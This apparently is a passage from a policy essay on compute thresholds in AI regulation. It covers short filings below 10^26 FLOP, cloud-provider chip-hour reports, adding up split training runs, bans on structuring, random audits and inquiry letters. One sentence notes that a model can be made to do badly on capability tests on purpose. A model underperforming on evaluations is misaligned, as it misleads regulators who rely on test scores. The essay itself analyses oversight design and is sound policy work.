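California's latest plans don't include a registry of AI models. The recommendations that the Governor announced in November 2026 include mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on them. The announcement mentions a state registry under a new law, AB 1405, but that registry will list auditors of AI systems.

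According to the announcement, all AI companies would have to follow the baseline standards. If lawmakers applied that literally, no company could avoid the standards by training a smaller model, but even a three-person start-up would have to meet them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

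SB 53 contains a reasonable test for any new threshold. The California Department of Technology must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds do well on the first two criteria, but whether outsiders can verify them depends largely on the registry's design.

### A short filing at a lower total

A state could keep its full duties at 10^26 FLOP and require a short filing from 10^25. The form would need only the model's compute total, the method used to calculate it, the margin of error, the earlier models it builds on, and the owner of the chips. EPA can't measure avoidance of its emissions threshold mainly because it lacks reports from facilities below 25,000 tonnes, and a short form would prevent the same gap in an AI registry.

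A developer using 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its compute by nearly 90% to avoid the registration form. A developer using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid it by cutting about a tenth, but would save only a little paperwork.

There would still be too few models for a convincing bunching test across the industry. The filings would be more useful for following one company over time. Suppose a company's totals could fall anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale. The chance that any one of them is at least 9 × 10^25 is:

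log₁₀(10/9) ≈ 0.046

The chance of three such totals in a row would then be about one in 10,000. But a company often trains several models on the same chips with a similar budget, so its totals aren't independent, and the real probability would be much higher. Three such totals would be harder to explain if the company had doubled its number of chips in the meantime.

The burden on small developers seems light. If the form took 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost $4,000, or about 0.01% of the $35 million that a 10^25 FLOP run cost in 2023. David Sacks's objection to a 10^25 threshold applies much more strongly to full safety duties than to a short form. Small companies might reasonably worry that the form will grow, so a legislature should list its contents in the law rather than leave them to an agency.

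The federal government may object to any expansion of state rules. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a state added dozens of new filers, federal lawyers would have another argument that its law is too burdensome.

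Trade secrets are a more serious concern for the companies. Competitors can learn something about a developer's budget from a compute total and, combined with test scores, about how efficiently it trains. New York lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they keep the full versions for five years, and it exempts incident reports from its public records law. Compute filings would need a similar exemption. The state could publish only that a model's training compute falls between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. SB 53's criterion of outside verification doesn't require public figures, because an auditor or an agency can check them.

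Filing compute totals separately in several states would create more paperwork and more places from which the figures could be stolen. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The same platform could carry compute totals, so a developer would need to file only once.

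### Adding up related runs

If each filing names the model from the previous stage, software can follow the chain and add up the compute of a run that a developer has split among subsidiaries. The duty to file should depend on this running total. If it depended on the size of each new stage, a company could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into 13 stages, each below 10^25, and file nothing.

New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat such subsidiaries as one developer. A private company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, which would help an official notice that two registered developers have the same owners. A publicly traded company has to name only owners with 50% or more, so an investor who owns 30% of each of two public developers wouldn't appear.

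Seferis and Fist's cloud method would add up everything a customer does. Following the chain produces fewer false alarms because unrelated models have separate chains.

Some families of models would remain ambiguous, such as two models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each that a developer trained from copies of one base at 6 × 10^25. A legislature should probably not count the two branches together, because companies routinely make several products from one base, but the filings would at least show the regulator that the two models share a base.

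Companies that adapt someone else's model may not know how much compute it took to train. The form should let them name the model and write "unknown" for its compute. The state could also exempt anyone who adds only a few per cent to the compute used to train another developer's model, which would cover nearly all ordinary fine-tuning.

### Reports from compute providers

A developer calculates its own total, so the short filing alone fails SB 53's test that others can verify the figure. Compute providers could supply an independent record by reporting, each quarter, the chip type and chip-hours for every customer above a certain level. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so that would be a sensible level for a year's use. It equals about 800 H100s rented continuously.

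The regulator would then compare the two reports. A developer that declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation should have used about 62.5 million H100-hours. If its provider reports 90 million, the same utilisation gives:

90 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The mismatch gives the regulator something specific to ask about, but it doesn't prove an offence, because the developer may have used the extra hours for experiments or for answering customers' requests.

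Most of the cost would come from identifying customers reliably. Many customers would be companies that use the chips only to run chatbots, and they have a legitimate interest in privacy because chip-hours reveal how fast a business is growing. The reports should therefore leave out code, data and the content of requests, and list each customer by an ID number instead of a name. Officials would look up the name only when the figures didn't match or no developer had filed. Every provider would have to use the same ID number for the same customer, or a training run split among three providers would look like three small customers.

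A developer with its own data centres has no provider, so it would have to file a list of its clusters and their capacity. A California bill would go further for large frontier developers, requiring them to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and customers. The reports would be subject to independent verification, and the state could limit the compute that goes into building more capable systems. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

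These reports would be close to the compute accounting that Dean and Larsen propose. But if the bill defines a large frontier developer as SB 53 does, a company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would not have to file monthly reports and would face no limit. The bill would then give companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, without giving the state a way to see which ones were doing so. So it would need a lower filing threshold more than the current law does.

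### Should structuring be an offence?

An AI law could copy the American ban on structuring cash transactions and forbid developers from dividing training work among models, companies or providers to avoid a compute threshold. This would cover tricks that the counting rules don't anticipate. For example, it could apply to a developer that arranged for a supposedly independent company to add the last 20% of the compute, which the EU's one-third rule might otherwise allow.

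Violations of a ban on deliberate avoidance would be hard to prove, because developers have ordinary reasons to train in stages or distil a model. A prosecutor would need emails or witnesses to show that a developer split a particular training run to avoid a report. A vague ban could also make honest developers nervous about ordinary methods, and some would hire lawyers to approve their training plans.

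Lawmakers could limit the harm by making the offence apply only if the parts together exceed the threshold. Designing a system to stay under the threshold would then remain clearly lawful, whatever a company's managers wrote to each other. Congress made a similar change for cash after the IRS seized legally earned money from people who had only split their deposits.

A good counting rule catches most avoidance without asking about motive, so a ban on avoidance makes sense only as a backstop. The EU already has a different backstop in the Commission's power to designate models. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent to use this power, but developers can't know in advance whether it will.

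### Random audits below the threshold

Inspectors who open only suspicious files never learn how often ordinary files look the same. A registry could avoid this by also checking some short filings at random. Suppose developers submit 60 a year and inspectors choose six. A developer that files one false total a year has a 10% chance of an audit each time, and over five years the chance of at least one audit is:

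1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

With a maximum fine like California's $1 million, the expected cost of cheating would be at most $100,000 a year, which wouldn't deter a large company. The audits would be more useful for estimating how many filings are false. If inspectors checked 30 randomly chosen filings and found no false totals, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one filing in ten was false.

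They could then test whether their warning signs work. If they found false totals in three of ten suspicious files but only one of 30 randomly chosen files, the signs would be useful. If the two rates were about the same, the office should stop using them.

Audits cost much more than forms. For a small developer, an inspector should be able to do most of the work remotely, by comparing the filing with invoices, job logs and the size of the finished model. New York charges large frontier developers for the cost of running its system, in shares that the state sets, and it could fund random audits the same way without billing the smaller companies it checks. Two new laws will soon give California a pool of possible inspectors. AB 1405 sets independence standards for registered auditors, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, which is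 harder than checking a compute total.

### Using more than one measure

If a law's duties depend only on compute, a developer can avoid them by keeping that one number below the threshold. Adding other measures makes avoidance harder only if exceeding any one of them triggers the duties. If a company must exceed all of them, as with California's strictest duties, it can still avoid the duties by staying below one.

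Some laws and proposals already use measures other than compute. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which guides the European Commission when it designates models, includes test results and the number of business users as well as compute. A proposed California ballot measure would create a California AI Safety Commission to register frontier AI companies, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission would decide each year which companies it covered, using tests of scale that include valuation. Founders who want to raise money are unlikely to seek a lower valuation to avoid registering.

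SB 53's criteria show what each measure is good for. The ratings below are judgments.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for one model | Yes, as an estimate | Mostly | Only with records of the chips |
| All the compute a company uses in a year | Roughly | Yes | Partly, from cloud bills, chip sales and power use |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts |
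| Valuation | Yes | For listed companies | For listed companies |
| Scores on capability tests | No | No | Yes, after release |

A company's total compute for the year is the most useful addition. A developer that kept two models at 9 × 10^25 operations each could not get below a yearly limit of 10^26 by dividing its work differently. The limit would also cover companies that reach it through hundreds of harmless experiments. That is tolerable if they only have to file a short form, but harder to defend if they must adopt safety frameworks and undergo outside audits. A rule that applies when a company exceeds any one of several limits therefore suits the short form better than the full duties.

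Test scores would catch efficient models that need little compute, which compute thresholds can't. But a developer can't know the scores before training and can deliberately make a model do badly on a test, so test scores are better suited to a designation power like the EU's than to a rule that companies must apply to themselves.

### Changing the threshold on a schedule

California's yearly review of the SB 53 definitions has no end date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53, so a federal threshold could largely determine what it recommends. New York's office will publish recommended updates every year from 2028. Only the legislature can change the definitions in either state, whereas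 the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU threshold as technology improves.

Regular reviews mainly serve to keep the threshold near the most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote before the legislature passed SB 53, advised lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number. John Bailey makes the related argument in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

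Changing the threshold also helps to reveal avoidance, as changes in contract limits did in Colombia. Suppose the legislature lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps the short filing. A company whose last two models took 9.4 × 10^25 and 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP now reports two models at 6.6 × 10^25 and 6.8 × 10^25, although its competitors' totals have grown. That is good evidence that the company is following the threshold, and the regulator can see it only because the short filing covers both periods. Developers are also less likely to end up just below an unround figure like 7 × 10^25 by habit.

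Developers plan large runs months ahead, so they would need perhaps a year's notice of a new threshold, with the old one still applying to runs already under way. Yearly recommendations that legislatures vote on seem safer than an automatic formula, even though legislatures will often be late. If developers need only a third as much compute each year for the same result, a formula tied to efficiency would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the full duties would soon apply to companies that nobody had meant to cover.

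### One project in two registries

A company with $800 million in revenue that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP might release a new one and report that training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP. One state's registry has a single threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Another state also requires short filings for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, as well as reports from compute providers. The company could have arrived at its figure in several ways.

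| What really happened | Entry with the single threshold | Entries with the lower filing tier |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran out of money for chips | None | A filing at 9 × 10^25, and chip-hours that match |
| Managers cut a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 to avoid the duties | None | A filing at 9 × 10^25, and chip-hours that match |
| Training took 1.3 × 10^26, and the company understated it | None | A filing at 9 × 10^25, and chip-hours that suggest 1.3 × 10^26 |
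| The company took two models from a base of 6 × 10^25 | None | Two filings at 9 × 10^25 that name the same base |
| The company told customers 9 × 10^25 but filed nothing | None | About 62.5 million chip-hours, and no filing |

The regulator with the single threshold has no entry for the company in any of these cases and may never have heard of it. If the company had once trained a model above 10^26, a registry like New York's would list its name and owners but nothing about the new model.

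The lower tier distinguishes training runs with understated compute, shared base models and missing filings from other cases. It doesn't show whether a company kept its run below the threshold on purpose or because it ran out of money. Both are lawful, so a regulator can accept that uncertainty, but a legislature deciding where to set the threshold would want to know how often companies stay below it on purpose.

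The result also depends on who owns the chips. If the company in the third row had trained in its own data centre, the regulator would have only the company's false total and its list of clusters. The row would look like the first one unless a random audit, an employee or the site's electricity use suggested otherwise.

### Asking before punishing

Suppose ten short filings in one year give totals within 10% of the main threshold. Perhaps seven developers stopped there because of money or chips, two trimmed their runs to avoid the duties, and one filed a false total. A regulator that fined all ten would punish nine companies that had broken no law. Even a formal investigation would cost each company a lot in legal fees, whereas a letter with three or four questions might take an engineer a day to answer.

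The letter should ask about facts the regulator can check, such as which jobs the total includes, whether it leaves out repeated calculations, what else the chips were doing at the time, and which other models share the same weights or training data. It needn't ask why the developer stopped at 9 × 10^25, because stopping there is lawful. Motive would matter only if the records showed that the parts of a split run added up to more than 10^26 and the state had banned structuring.

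Asking a question also gives the regulator firmer grounds for a penalty, because it can punish a false answer instead of relying on a suspicious pattern. This works only if lying is expensive. Over a full year, New York's daily penalty for false information would cost the smallest covered company only about 0.07% of its revenue. In the EU, the largest fines also apply to providers that give the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

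A letter warns a developer that is cheating, and the developer might then delete its logs. The law should therefore require developers to keep job records for several years, as New York already does for the unredacted versions of published documents. If the developer uses a provider, the regulator can get the provider's records before writing to the developer. If the developer owns its chips, the warning is a disadvantage, and an inspector with a credible tip from an employee may have to visit without notice.

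The letters should stay confidential, because investors and customers would probably treat a public list of questioned companies as a list of suspects. The office should also record how each inquiry ends, so that after a few years it would know what share of its flags were false alarms.
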